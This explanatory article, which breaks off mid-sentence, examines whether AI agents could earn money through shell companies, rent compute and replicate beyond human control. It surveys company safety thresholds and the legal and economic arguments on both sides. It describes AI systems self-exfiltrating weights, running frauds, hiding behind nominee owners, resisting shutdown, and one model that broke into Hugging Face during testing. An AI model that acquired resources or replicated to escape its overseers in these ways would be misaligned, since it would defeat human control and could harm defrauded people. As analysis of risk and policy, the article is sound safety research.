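# Could AI systems survive and replicate on their own by running businesses through shell companies?

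## The danger threshold and what it would take to cross it

A self-sustaining AI would earn money and use it to pay for the computers it runs on, with no person in charge of it. It would keep running for as long as its income covered its bills, and with money to spare, it could start copies of itself. OpenAI made this possibility a formal test of danger in December 2023, when it published its rules for deciding which of its models were too dangerous to release or develop further.

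A model's weights are the file of numbers that training produces, and whoever holds that file can run the model. An agent is a model joined to software that lets it use tools and act over many steps, such as browsing websites, writing programs or making payments. An agent's main running cost is inference, which means running the model to get output. Inference takes compute, meaning processors and machine time, which cloud companies rent by the hour.

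### OpenAI's autonomy scale

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out a four-level scale for four kinds of catastrophic risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion; and "model autonomy". OpenAI defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severely harm or kill many people. It tracked autonomy because people could use an autonomous model for large-scale misuse that adapts to change and evades shutdown, and because a model needs autonomy before it can steal its own weights, improve itself or acquire resources.

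| Level | What the model can do | OpenAI's reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions when someone explicitly tells it to | Each step is clear and its outcome easy to understand |
| Medium | Complete varied chains of actions and acquire resources, such as a rented Amazon server or a job on the freelance site Fiverr; or, with simple supporting software, do well-specified coding tasks on a small code base | The model understands programming well and copes moderately with real-world errors |
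| High | Do new, open-ended machine-learning work on a production code base, as a significant step towards self-improvement | AI research speeds up at once, but the gains may be bounded and the model still lacks free access to compute |
| Critical | Survive and replicate at a profit, steal its own weights, or do AI research with no human help | People would find the model very hard to control, or its research could set off runaway self-improvement |

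The first part of the critical definition is "Model can profitably survive and replicate in the wild given minimal human instruction". OpenAI explained "given minimal human instruction" as "without listing explicit approaches". A model would also reach the critical level if it could copy its own weights out of its developer's systems despite the security then in place (self-exfiltration), or if it could do fully autonomous AI research, for instance finding and confirming a way to double compute efficiency.

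The medium level already included renting a server and finishing a paid job. The high level concerned machine-learning research rather than money. The scale therefore had no step between completing one job on Fiverr and earning enough from many jobs to be self-supporting. A model might have partial success for a long time between those two points, for example by covering half its costs or running at a profit until its first account is blocked.

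Under the rules that OpenAI (2023) adopted, the company scored each model before and after safeguards. It could deploy a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that score was high or lower. If a model reached the critical level, or OpenAI forecast that it would, OpenAI had to add enough safeguards to bring the score down to high before it resumed work on the model's capabilities, though it could continue work to make the model safer. It also needed dependable evidence that the model would not start critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to. OpenAI had to protect a model's weights against theft by the time the model reached high. A Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the company's leaders decided, and the board could overrule them.

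All of these duties fall on a developer that still controls the model. They provide no way to act against a copy already running elsewhere, which is why OpenAI set the threshold before that point. OpenAI also called its thresholds "speculative" and promised to refine them.

### What each word requires

OpenAI did not define the individual terms in its sentence, so the threshold could be easy or hard to cross, depending on how strictly one reads them.

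"Profitably" means that the money a system earns from others must cover inference, servers, fees and anything else it buys. A system that relies on a donation, or whose founder pays the bill for the model, survives but not profitably. OpenAI's wording doesn't specify how long earnings must cover expenses. One good month would be weak evidence, and a fair trial would run well past the date when the starting money would have run out without new income. OpenAI also didn't require the earnings to be honest, so the proceeds of fraud would count as income.

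To "survive" is to keep going through disturbances that nobody steps in to repair, such as an expired payment card, a suspended marketplace account, or a change to a supplier's software that breaks the agent's programs. OpenAI's definition does not cover deliberate shutdown, which is harder to get past. OpenAI mentions it only in the rationale, where it wrote that such a model "might" also be able to adapt to people trying to shut it down. On the minimum reading, the system has to last among customers and suppliers who do not care what it is, but does not have to withstand people who are trying to track it down. The word "survive" also leaves open whether one particular copy must last. A line of copies can persist while most of them fail, as long as new ones start at least as fast as old ones close.

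Replication here means creating another running instance of the system with its own computer and its own money. Two instances on one server, paid for from one account, do twice the work, but a single blocked card stops both. To replicate, a system needs a surplus large enough to set up the next copy and a way for that copy to get its own accounts.

"In the wild" means that the system must operate outside any machine, account or market that a developer or evaluator controls. The customers must be real, and so must the banks and hosting companies, which may refuse to serve the system. A simulated shop does not meet this condition, and laboratory trials in which models have copied themselves to other machines meet only part of it.

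OpenAI's explanation of "minimal human instruction" allows a person to set the goal but not to supply the plan. Someone may tell the agent to earn enough to keep running, but if they also tell it which service to sell, where to advertise and which host to use, the success is partly theirs. A model could therefore cross the threshold without having its own goal of surviving, because the threshold concerns what it can do when asked. OpenAI separately required evidence of alignment to address what a model might do without being asked.

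The phrase also limits human instruction but not human help. A freelancer the agent hires takes instructions from it rather than giving them. A person who lends their name to a bank account, or signs as the director of a company, may never direct anything. On a plain reading, neither would keep a model below the threshold. A shell company is a registered company with little or no business of its own, which people use to hold accounts, contracts or assets. If an agent could act through one, the company would be the customer named on the server contract. If a human director actually made the decisions, however, a person would be in charge and the system would not be self-sustaining in the sense used here.

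### Copying the weights, or copying only the agent

There is a further ambiguity in "replicate", and it affects nearly every estimate of cost and risk: what exactly gets copied.

An AI system that copies its weights to another computer puts the whole model there. The file is large, and the new machine needs enough specialised processors to run it. Those processors cost money even when no customer is paying. Once the copy is running, it no longer depends on a model provider, and the model's developer cannot switch it off, although the company that owns the machine still can.

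The alternative is to copy only the agent's instructions, notes from earlier work, programs and passwords, which can fit on a cheap server. For every step of reasoning, the new copy sends a request to a company that runs the model and charges by use. Nobody has to steal anything, and the copy pays for inference only when it works. But it depends on a provider that processes every request and can close the account. If that happens, the copy might move to a different provider and a different model, which would then run the business in place of the model that started it.

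The subject of OpenAI's sentence is the "model", which, read strictly, suggests that replication means copying the weights. An agent that opens another account to rent its model has not replicated the model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, leans the same way. It describes autonomous replication as models copying themselves across servers, managing their own deployment and generating revenue to sustain their operations. But OpenAI listed self-exfiltration as a separate trigger, so the replication clause cannot have depended on theft of the weights. It covers a model that is already outside the company's systems, however it got there. The distinction may matter little to customers, banks and police while the business is running, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to stop it, because the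 provider of a rented model can also cut off access.

### Autonomous replication and adaptation

Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is the usual name for an AI system's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adjust to obstacles without human help. METR, then called ARC Evals, brought the term into use in 2023 through its tests of language-model agents. OpenAI adopted it the same year and placed ARA evaluations under model autonomy in its framework.

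ARA covers more than self-sustaining businesses. A worm, a program that spreads by breaking into computers and running there without permission, also replicates, and one with a capable model inside it could adapt as well. A worm relies on security holes and needs no profit, because it doesn't pay for the computers it uses. OpenAI's word "profitably" suggests a system that earns money to rent its machines, though the sentence doesn't rule out one that also breaks into some.

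Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set a threshold before OpenAI did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, by analogy with laboratory biosafety levels. The third level covered any system that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed "low-level autonomous capabilities". In practice, Anthropic measured autonomy with a set of tasks. According to *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policies with government guidance by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the model card for Claude 3 set the boundary for autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) at passing at least half of the tasks, where success in one attempt out of ten counted as a pass.

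Anthropic's threshold was much lower than OpenAI's. A model could reach it by succeeding one time in ten on half the tasks and never on the rest. If a real operation needed five such steps in a row, each with a one-in-ten chance and no retries, it would succeed once in 100,000 tries. Agents can usually retry, so the true odds would be better, but crossing Anthropic's threshold was still an early warning and did not show that a model could survive on its own. IAPS objected that such a threshold is hard to translate into a level of risk to society. OpenAI's wording described the danger directly but gave no test for it.

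Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, came closest to the case of a business that rents its computers. Its autonomy level described a model that could acquire resources on its own and use them to run and sustain additional copies of itself on rented hardware. The description did not cover hacked machines or mention profit, although the model would need money to keep renting hardware. It also implied copies of the model itself, so an agent that only opened new accounts with a model provider might not qualify.

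### How the thresholds were revised

All three companies have since moved away from these early thresholds, and OpenAI explained its change most fully. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, split model autonomy into separate parts. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, for which OpenAI sets thresholds and prepares safeguards. ARA became a Research Category, which OpenAI studies without setting a threshold. So did "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

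OpenAI would now track a risk only if it met five criteria. The risk had to have a plausible path to severe harm, and OpenAI had to be able to measure the capability involved. The harm had to be severe, which OpenAI defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also had to be impossible to cause with existing tools other than frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy once it had begun. OpenAI wrote that the threat models for ARA and long-range autonomy were "not yet sufficiently mature" for tracking but could qualify later.

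It did not say which criterion ARA failed. Measurement is a likely candidate, because a full test would require letting a model operate freely in real markets. A self-sustaining business also fits poorly with the requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable, because any damage might build up slowly, and whether anyone could still reverse it is disputed.

The 2025 wording also redefined ARA as a model's ability to stay running, copy itself, withstand attempts to shut it down, obtain what it needs to keep going and expand, and commit illegal acts, all of which together would amount to causing severe harm. The 2023 definition had mentioned profit but not crime, and had treated resistance to shutdown only as a possible consequence. The new definition also excluded cases that relied on capabilities OpenAI tracked separately, such as hacking. An AI system that sold legal services online,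 paid its server bills and multiplied would have met the 2023 definition. It would probably not meet the 2025 one, because it would break no law and cause no severe harm.

OpenAI's rules required it to halt further development of a model that reached the critical level in a Tracked Category until it had specified adequate safeguards. For ARA, the listed response was to convert it into a Tracked Category. Of the three abilities that qualified a model as critical in 2023, only autonomous research kept its own critical threshold.

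A related idea returned in May 2026 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. Its loss-of-control category has three tiers, and one example at the top tier is a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". But that tier describes a model that outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects and can hide from monitoring. A system with much weaker skills could conceivably earn enough to cover its own costs. OpenAI called the tiers exploratory, except those on self-improvement, and when it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

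In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would develop the framework further. It cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, and preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face during testing, and that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, confirmed the critical rating, the company's first for any model. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described work on a framework to codify the company's new practices, under which developers would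 set out a structured argument for safety before continuing a frontier training run.

These changes are mostly meant to keep models contained. OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research machines and extended automated monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the inference compute being monitored. The 2023 sentence was about what a model could do after escaping. A model that can break out of a test environment has a way to start, but that ability isn't evidence that it would be good at finding customers.

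Anthropic changed course earlier than OpenAI. Its October 2024 policy replaced the ARA threshold with a checkpoint for autonomous capabilities. A model that reached the checkpoint would get further testing but would not automatically need stronger safeguards. The thresholds that did require stronger safeguards concerned weapons of mass destruction and autonomous AI research (Anthropic, 2024). The company released a third version of the policy in February 2026, giving general reasons for the rewrite. It wanted to reinforce what had worked, improve what had not, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The policy now opens with recommendations for the whole industry, in a table of capability thresholds and the mitigations they would require. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force since July 2026 covers only the catastrophic risks that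 the company gives highest priority.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it still preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep. A similar trade-off could apply to the ARA thresholds. A threshold that nobody knows how to test offers limited protection, but removing it also removes a reason to develop the test.

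Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, the current one in December 2025, no longer has a separate level for replication on rented hardware. Its levels cover misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. DeepMind says it identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then sets each level at the minimum capabilities that such a path requires.

When METR compared the published policies of twelve companies that month, only Magic, a developer of coding models, listed ARA among the threats it covered. Others had broader categories that might include it, such as "loss of control" at xAI and Naver and "advanced autonomy" at Microsoft.

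### Three ways such a system could begin

Someone could steal a closed model's weights, or the model could copy itself out, and it could then run on machines that its developer does not control. Someone could also download an open-weight model, whose weights are public, connect it to agent software and leave it running with some starting money. Or someone could set up an agent on a paid service that supplies the model, give it an account and a goal, and stop supervising it.

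Only the first of these involves a failure of the developer's security, and it is the only one that OpenAI's stricter isolation of its research machines addresses. The provider of a paid service can still cut off an agent that runs on it, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, includes protections against misuse and misalignment in models the company has already deployed. Neither safeguard covers an open-weight model on a rented server, and the developer that released the model can't shut it down.

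## The case that companies would keep such a system alive

An open-weight model on a rented server runs only while someone pays for the server. The case for self-sustaining AI is that the payer could be a company that the AI itself runs. Legal scholars, AI researchers and bloggers have each supplied parts of this argument, which at its strongest has six premises:

1. Compute is for sale. Many companies rent out servers or charge for access to models.
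2. Those sellers need payment and a customer who can lawfully sign a contract. They do not need a human being to make the customer's decisions.
3. A company can be that customer. It can hold money and sign contracts, and software can decide what it does.
4. An AI system can earn more through its company than it spends, so it can go on paying indefinitely.
5. Companies are cheap and quick to form, so losing one is not fatal.
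6. Spare profit can pay for further copies, each with its own computer, money and company, and new copies can start faster than old ones close.

If all six hold, an AI system could survive and spread with no person in charge, without breaking into any machines or escaping from a laboratory. METR's early paper on ARA, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), did not require a system to steal its own weights, which the system might already have access to.

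### What the company is for

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, made the fullest case for the company's role, several years before language-model agents were in use. A program without a company could encrypt someone's files, demand a ransom and receive it in bitcoin. But it could not then lease property, open a bank account, sue to enforce a contract or order goods from Amazon, because these require an identity. A false human identity is a poor solution because creating one is a crime, the fraud could be discovered at any time, and business contacts expect to meet the same person again. Software could legally form a company, and different people could represent the company, as they do at ordinary firms.

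LoPucki's example was a vending-machine business that another law professor, Shawn Bayern, had imagined. The software hires people to install and stock the machines, checks that they have done so and pays them in bitcoin. LoPucki thought a simple program on a computer costing a few hundred dollars might manage this for years, until circumstances changed and it could not adapt. Language-model agents are much more adaptable, but they cost more to run. LoPucki's evidence that software could also run more complex businesses at a profit was weak, because it came largely from programs that had beaten people at chess, Go and the quiz show Jeopardy!

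In brief, the argument is that an AI could own and operate a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are not personally responsible for its debts. It could buy cloud compute in the company's name and run itself there without breaking any law. Even on this view, a cloud provider could turn the company away, most likely if a government were investigating it as a threat to national security.

Lawyers dispute whether an LLC can exist with no human or corporate owner, but the argument does not require an ownerless LLC. As Bayern noted on the Oxford Law Blogs (2019), US law plainly allows an LLC with a single owner, so one cooperative person could own the company on paper and leave the decisions to the software.

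*Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an August 2026 essay by Sonia Pearson and the economist Tyler Cowen, describes a similar arrangement. They call an agent "untethered" when its actions can't practically be traced to a legally accountable person or institution. Such an agent might not have to escape from anyone. It could operate behind a shell corporation that has a formal owner but "provides no true defendant or ability to satisfy claims". It could also pay someone to open an account for it. Victims could sue that person, but would recover little if the person had little money. In either case, a bank's know-your-customer checks might turn up a real name without revealing that software was making the decisions. Pearson and Cowen assume that untethered agents will exist, and ask whether making them hold capital would improve their behaviour. They don't try to show that agents can support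 themselves.

Some versions leave out the company. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) expect agents to hold cryptocurrency, because whoever has the key to a wallet controls the money without needing a bank's approval. Some providers of models and servers already accept cryptocurrency. An agent that relied on these providers would not need to be a lawful customer, but it would have fewer suppliers to choose from. Pearson and Cowen argue that wealth outside the financial system is partly trapped, because its holder cannot use it to buy property or enforce a contract.

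### Why pay for computers instead of breaking into them

A worm pays nothing for its computers, so anyone who argues that an AI would do better by renting them has to explain why. One reason is that a worm loses a machine when the owner finds and removes it, and it can't break into others once their owners patch the flaw it exploits.

In *AI Replication*, Chris Rohlf (2024) gave several reasons why worms that sweep across the internet have become less common since the 2010s. Owners patch their systems sooner, newer defences make flaws harder to exploit, and security teams detect outbreaks and work together to stop them as they happen. Attackers also now prefer stealthier methods, because a worm's repetitive activity is easy to notice. Two of the best-known recent worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, relied on the same flaw in older versions of Windows.

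An AI worm would also need machines with the specialised processors that large models run on, which many ordinary computers lack. Agents have spread by hacking in controlled tests since Rohlf, who is sceptical about AI replication in general, wrote that no existing model could carry out the break-ins. But *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), which reports such tests, notes that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and substantially more hardware.

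A cloud company also has much less reason to investigate a customer whose payments clear than to remove an intruder that uses its processors for free. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical cloud company whose customers mostly pay in cryptocurrency. An employee there doesn't know who the customers are, but they always pay on time and finding out isn't part of his job.

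The scene is fictional, and real hosting companies may be more curious about their customers. Renting also leaves invoices, payment records and company registrations that an investigator could follow. An AI that rents servers is therefore safer than a worm only while nobody has another reason to investigate it.

### Working for less than a person

The main reason to expect a profit is that agents can work for much less than people. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared the two on the same tasks. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while agents using two different models cost $0.94 and $2.39, a saving of 90 to 96%. But the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower. When one agent could not read a set of scanned bills, it made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet anyway, and a client who noticed would probably not pay for it.

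Agents have become much more reliable since then, at least in tests. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of 690 office tasks at about 36 cents each, whereas the best agent in 2024 had completed 43%. Fable 5 made a harmful mistake, such as emailing the wrong person, in 1.9% of cases. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, did better than the leading model of 2024 at about a hundredth of the cost.

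The saving can be large in skilled work too, but it depends on how the agent is built. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested agents that look for security flaws in a client's network. One version cost $18.21 an hour, while the average American penetration tester earns $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour for a 40-hour week. A second version found a similar number of flaws but cost $59 an hour, so it saved almost nothing.

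These comparisons are all with human workers. A self-sustaining AI would also have to compete with people who run their own agents and pay about the same for inference. Pearson and Cowen write that "an edge every agent has is not an edge," and they expect competition between agents to lower the price of agents' work and raise the price of compute. To make a profit, the AI would need customers willing to pay more than it would cost them to run an agent themselves.

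The LessWrong essay illustrates how narrow the margin might be. A fictional Agent A starts with $50, earns $40 for building a web page and spends $30 on using its model, a $10 profit. At those prices, it would break even if one client in four didn't pay. Its creator has told it to start a copy, with $50 of its own, once its balance passes $150, which would take 11 such jobs. In the story, it has $200 after two days and "a few jobs", so its later work must have been far more profitable. The author thought real agents could not yet survive alone, because they still got stuck and needed a person to rescue them.

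Qu and colleagues count failures and retries among the costs that revenue has to cover. They add that an agent would not need to be good at every kind of work or always profitable, because it could specialise in one narrow trade and draw on savings when business was slow.

### Honest trade or fraud

The money could come from lawful work or from crime. Rohlf's lawful options included freelance writing, software development, affiliate marketing and bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws). Most pay too little for a person to live on, but he thought pennies per transaction might be enough for a machine that never stops, and that one large bounty could cover several months of compute. Crime can pay much more. Rohlf put the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million.

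LoPucki expected companies run by software to do best in crime, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. Managers who break the law risk prison, while a company run by software can lose only its money. Qu and colleagues think that even an agent released for honest work could drift into crime if its goal was revenue and it found that crime paid better. They think training it to respect the law would make this less likely but would not rule it out.

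Honest trade depends most on the premise that the AI can make a profit, because it has to sell something for more than it costs to make while competing with other sellers. The AI also needs a stable identity, since good reviews and repeat customers belong to a particular account or company. But it doesn't need to replace lost copies quickly, because few people would be trying to shut them down.

Fraud makes profit easier, because the income doesn't depend on doing good work. In the LessWrong essay, one agent takes 20% deposits from clients and disappears, and it has copied itself dozens of times before the freelance platforms notice. A real fraudster would need to replace copies that quickly, since victims complain, platforms block accounts and police investigate. It would still need companies that looked legitimate in order to spend the money in the ordinary economy. The main advantage of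 paying for computers is that nobody has a reason to look for the AI, and fraud would give them one, so an AI could not count on both earning criminal income and going unnoticed.

### From one company to many

In 2018, according to LoPucki, some places let people form a company in as little as an hour, or for as little as $70, though Delaware charged $1,000 for its one-hour service. If an AI had copies in three jurisdictions, a court could dissolve one copy's company or seize its assets without affecting the other two. LoPucki also imagined ten jurisdictions that were each 90% likely to ban companies run by software. An AI with a company in each could expect one to survive on average. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance of at least one surviving would be about 65%.

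A person who tried the same thing would have to recruit someone to run each new company, or run them all and give a court grounds to treat them as one. LoPucki thought software avoided this problem because it is easy to copy, but a court might also treat companies run by identical copies as one.

Running many companies could be a burden. The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib point out that AT&T has not split into millions of subsidiaries, because doing so would hamper its operations. Pearson and Cowen reply that an untethered agent may have no internal operations to hamper. That may be true of an agent that does small, separate jobs, but one with long-term clients would lose more, because a new company does not inherit the old one's reputation.

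Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a response to the 2023 thresholds, that if an AI could survive, profit and replicate without instructions, "there is a good chance it can expand its footprint without bound". He added that if it got out, it might already be impossible to stop. He wanted OpenAI to set its critical threshold lower and to halt before a model reached it.

Mowshowitz did not explain how the growth would happen, but others have. METR's 2023 paper suggested that copies could spend their money on more copies, faster computation and better software, and might eventually train more advanced successors. In the LessWrong essay, each copy passes on notes about its mistakes, so later copies waste less money. Pearson and Cowen compare shutdown to an antibiotic, because if a shutdown misses some agents, those best at evading it survive and make more copies.

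Unlimited growth also requires demand to keep up with the number of copies. Even in the LessWrong essay, the freelance platforms are full after six months, margins are thin, and some lines of agents die out while others survive by finding something new to sell. A modest surplus could keep a small population going without making it large.

### The premises in dispute

Few people dispute that compute is for sale or that companies are cheap to form. The disagreement is mainly about profit, legal identity and whether the system could make new copies faster than existing ones are shut down.

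Qu and colleagues concede that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves financially for long in realistic conditions. They also note a lack of tests that measure an agent's income and costs together, so an agent that scores well on completing tasks may still lose money.

The premise about legal identity requires more than a registered company. LoPucki argued in 2018 that US states could not tell who controlled the companies they registered. A self-sustaining AI would also need banks and hosting companies to accept it as a customer, and anyone who lent it their name would have to leave it in control.

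Qu and colleagues describe the third dispute as a race between new copies and takedowns. They conclude that cloud companies and governments could make such systems rarer but could not rule them out. The race comparison doesn't support so firm a conclusion, because a line of agents would die out if takedowns outpaced new copies for long enough. Each replacement would need a new computer and new accounts, and a provider that had closed one copy's account might recognise the next.

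## The case that it would fail, or would matter less than feared

Some skeptics expect a self-sustaining AI to lose money or access to compute, in which case its copies could be shut down faster than it replaces them. Others accept that it might last for years but think it might not be very dangerous, because its ability to stay in business is a poor guide to how much harm it can do.

Much of the argument took place on LessWrong. Segerie (2024) argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (ARA) that people worried about AI were neglecting ARA and that the world was approaching a point of no return. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that ARA was not a compelling threat.

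### Competition from agents with owners

A commenter on *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a 2026 forum post about open-source agents that fund themselves, gave the clearest version of the economic objection. The commenter granted the hidden system the best possible case, in which its open-weight model was the best on the market. Even then, it would have to compete with companies running the same model. Filled out a little, the argument goes like this:

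1. Anyone can download the model, so the hidden system has no skill that its rivals lack.
2. Companies pay less to run their agents, because they buy compute, storage and electricity on a large scale.
3. Companies also find clients more easily. They have business contacts and reputations, and a client who receives bad work knows whom to sue.
4. As long as the work pays more than it costs, companies start more agents, and the price falls towards their costs.
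5. The hidden system's costs are higher than that price, so it loses money on every job until its savings run out.

Small handicaps would be enough to make a hidden AI system unprofitable. Suppose a company's agent can do a job for $1.00, and competition has pushed the price down to $1.05. A hidden system that pays 10% more for everything spends $1.10. If clients also want 5% off for dealing with a seller they know nothing about, it receives about $1.00 and loses about 10 cents. Cheaper inference would not solve this, because its rivals' costs would fall too.

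A commenter on Segerie's post reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. The commenter expects that long before an AI can run a business alone, companies will let their agents rent servers and start more agents, while managers keep enough control to shut down any that malfunction. Competition between these companies will raise the price of compute and lower the price of AI services, as Pearson and Cowen also expect, until the two prices meet and an AI without an owner can't make a profit. The commenter found this only slightly reassuring because, although managers would have legal authority over their agents, no single step in such a company's growth would give anyone an obvious reason to stop it.

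The fourth step is the weakest. Companies have to pay staff and taxes, and their owners want a return on their money. *The Agentic Clusterfuck* itself assumes that people will start large numbers of agents only if the returns beat the market by enough to compensate for the risk. A system with no owner only has to break even. If companies stop adding agents once the price falls to 15% above their running costs, a hidden system whose total handicap is 10% can survive. The argument therefore holds only if the handicap is larger than the overheads and profit that companies have to cover, and the commenters gave no figures for either.

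Honest companies do not compete for ransoms, so an AI might avoid competing with them by turning to crime. The commenter on *The Agentic Clusterfuck* thought that drug cartels and hostile intelligence agencies would take over that market, using the same advantages as legitimate companies on a smaller scale. This is less convincing than the argument about honest work. Criminal groups lack some of those advantages, since they cannot advertise openly or sue a supplier. A new fraudster can also succeed without offering a lower price than existing ones, as long as it finds a victim they have missed.

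Some people have proposed deliberately creating competition for rogue AIs. Another commenter on the same post suggested privately building an AI system to take the easy ways of making money online, so that none would be left for rogue agents, but recognised that its legitimate owners would not use scams or ransomware, so those would remain available. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes a more aggressive proposal by Vermeer for a "digital vermin" program that would rapidly occupy computers and compete with a rogue AI for resources. Vermeer was unsure whether the program could compete effectively, and it would itself be fast-spreading software.

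### Cutting off the supply of compute

A system that can make money still has to find someone who will sell it compute. Ngo thought it might be hard to prevent an AI from earning money through crime, but relatively easy to prevent it from paying for compute. Ngo added that the more work the agents did, the easier they would be to detect and shut down. If so, a system that used its profits to make copies would put its existing copies at risk.

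Others in the discussion doubted that anyone could control the supply of ordinary data-centre machines with eight Nvidia H100 processors, which many companies sell or rent out. One commenter had rented three of these machines the week before without an identity check. Another thought the agents could form dozens or hundreds of separate groups, so that finding one would not expose the rest, and pointed out that governments have rarely eliminated insurgent groups and hacker networks completely.

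It was less clear whether such machines could run the largest models. A model too big for one machine has to be split across several, which pass intermediate results to each other over a network. One commenter estimated the speed of a ten-terabyte model split across 20 machines. The machines would have to pass on about 32 kilobytes for each token (a word or part of a word), so a connection of one gigabyte per second could handle at most about 30,000 tokens per second. At half that speed, each machine would use roughly 20 to 25% of its processing power. The commenter called this setup borderline but probably workable.

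A workable setup may still be uncompetitive. The system has to pay for the whole machine even if most of its processing power sits idle. If it avoids large data centres to escape notice, it may pay much more for inference than its rivals.

The two sides disagreed less than it seemed. The commenter who compared the agents to insurgents did not expect them to obtain even 5% of the world's AI processors, and thought people could keep them from getting most of the supply. The commenter claimed only that AI systems of roughly human ability might be difficult to eliminate completely. Ngo could accept that a few would survive and still think they would not matter much.

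### Whether survival is a good measure of danger

Ngo expected self-sustaining AIs to live "at the fringes of human society", constantly evading people who tried to find them. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve themselves as fast as the leading AI companies improved their models, with far less compute. If they grew enough to spend large sums, they would have to deceive the police as well. Ngo thought a superintelligence could do all this, and that it would be terrible if one did. But for models around or slightly above human ability, other threats seemed much more worrying to him.

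Those threats come from models that people deploy on purpose. While a few hidden systems struggled to survive, millions of other models would be doing work that people had assigned them, including AI research. Some of these might be misaligned, pursuing goals their developers did not intend. A misaligned model inside an AI company would not need to earn an income or find a server, because the company would already provide everything it needed to do harm.

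Ngo also argued that ARA was a low bar, because most people could do the tasks involved in buying compute, whereas the more plausible routes to disaster required expert or superhuman hacking. Another participant replied that ARA would take the skills of a decent software engineer, though not an amazing one. Ngo conceded that this was probably right but did not think it changed the conclusion.

According to Ngo, researchers introduced ARA mainly as a benchmark, because it was easier to measure than the dangers it roughly correlated with, and people later came to treat it as a danger in its own right. The participant who disagreed about software engineers accepted that ARA was not a compelling threat by itself, but thought it a reasonable place to draw a line. In this participant's view, most of the direct dangers are probably beyond a model that cannot support and copy itself. A model that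 can would need only moderate skill at improving itself for the situation to look frightening, and evaluators might struggle to show that it lacked that skill.

Ngo agreed that ruling out ARA would rule out most danger, because the bar for ARA was so low. Both could therefore use the same test, treating a failure as reassuring and a pass as a reason to investigate further.

Relying on a failed test has two problems. The participants recognised that a model might be unable to survive outside an AI company but still do serious damage inside one if staff gave it wide access and few controls. The test also depends on models learning to support themselves before they acquire more dangerous skills, such as hacking, and in 2026 that order began to look doubtful. Qu and colleagues found little evidence in April that agents could support themselves for long, yet by September OpenAI had rated Astra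 at its critical level for cybersecurity.

The participants also disagreed about what would happen if AI companies slowed down to deal with a serious risk. Hidden systems could then keep improving and overtake them. Ngo replied that if governments and companies could coordinate a large slowdown, they could also severely restrict hidden systems. The other participant thought cutting off these systems completely might be harder than slowing down companies, which have human employees and are easier to track. This participant guessed that quite powerful AIs at large might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work.

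### How much harm a surviving population could do

*Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 forum post, compares agents that replicate by copying about 50 kilobytes of text, rather than their weights, to computer viruses. It predicts that these agents will run cryptocurrency scams, send phishing messages and spam, and use up compute and bandwidth. Computer viruses waste people's money and time and damage trust, but they are not a risk to civilisation. They can be very hard to remove, though. In 2021, police from eight countries seized servers and made arrests to stop the malicious software Emotet, but within a year it was spreading again.

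Others expect much worse. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the copies that are hardest to stop would replace the rest, much as Pearson and Cowen expect, and people might permanently lose control. Segerie gave a 60% chance of a gradual loss of control, but only if an AI could fully adapt, including by hiding and resisting shutdown. Segerie also expected the number of copies to level off eventually, and thought people could probably stop early versions that caused enough disruption.

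These predictions differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how much the agents would improve. In *The Inevitable Evolution of AI Agents*, the essay about the fictional Agent A, agents improve without new training because copies inherit notes on earlier mistakes and the agents with the most profitable methods make the most copies of themselves. But a company's agents could keep the same kind of notes, and a company with thousands of clients would collect lessons faster.

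Margot Stakenborg, in the 2026 essay *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, calculated that a self-sustaining AI could make a good living and still be unable to carry out ambitious plans. The calculation starts from *T*, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. The agent's chance of completing a task of *t* hours is then:

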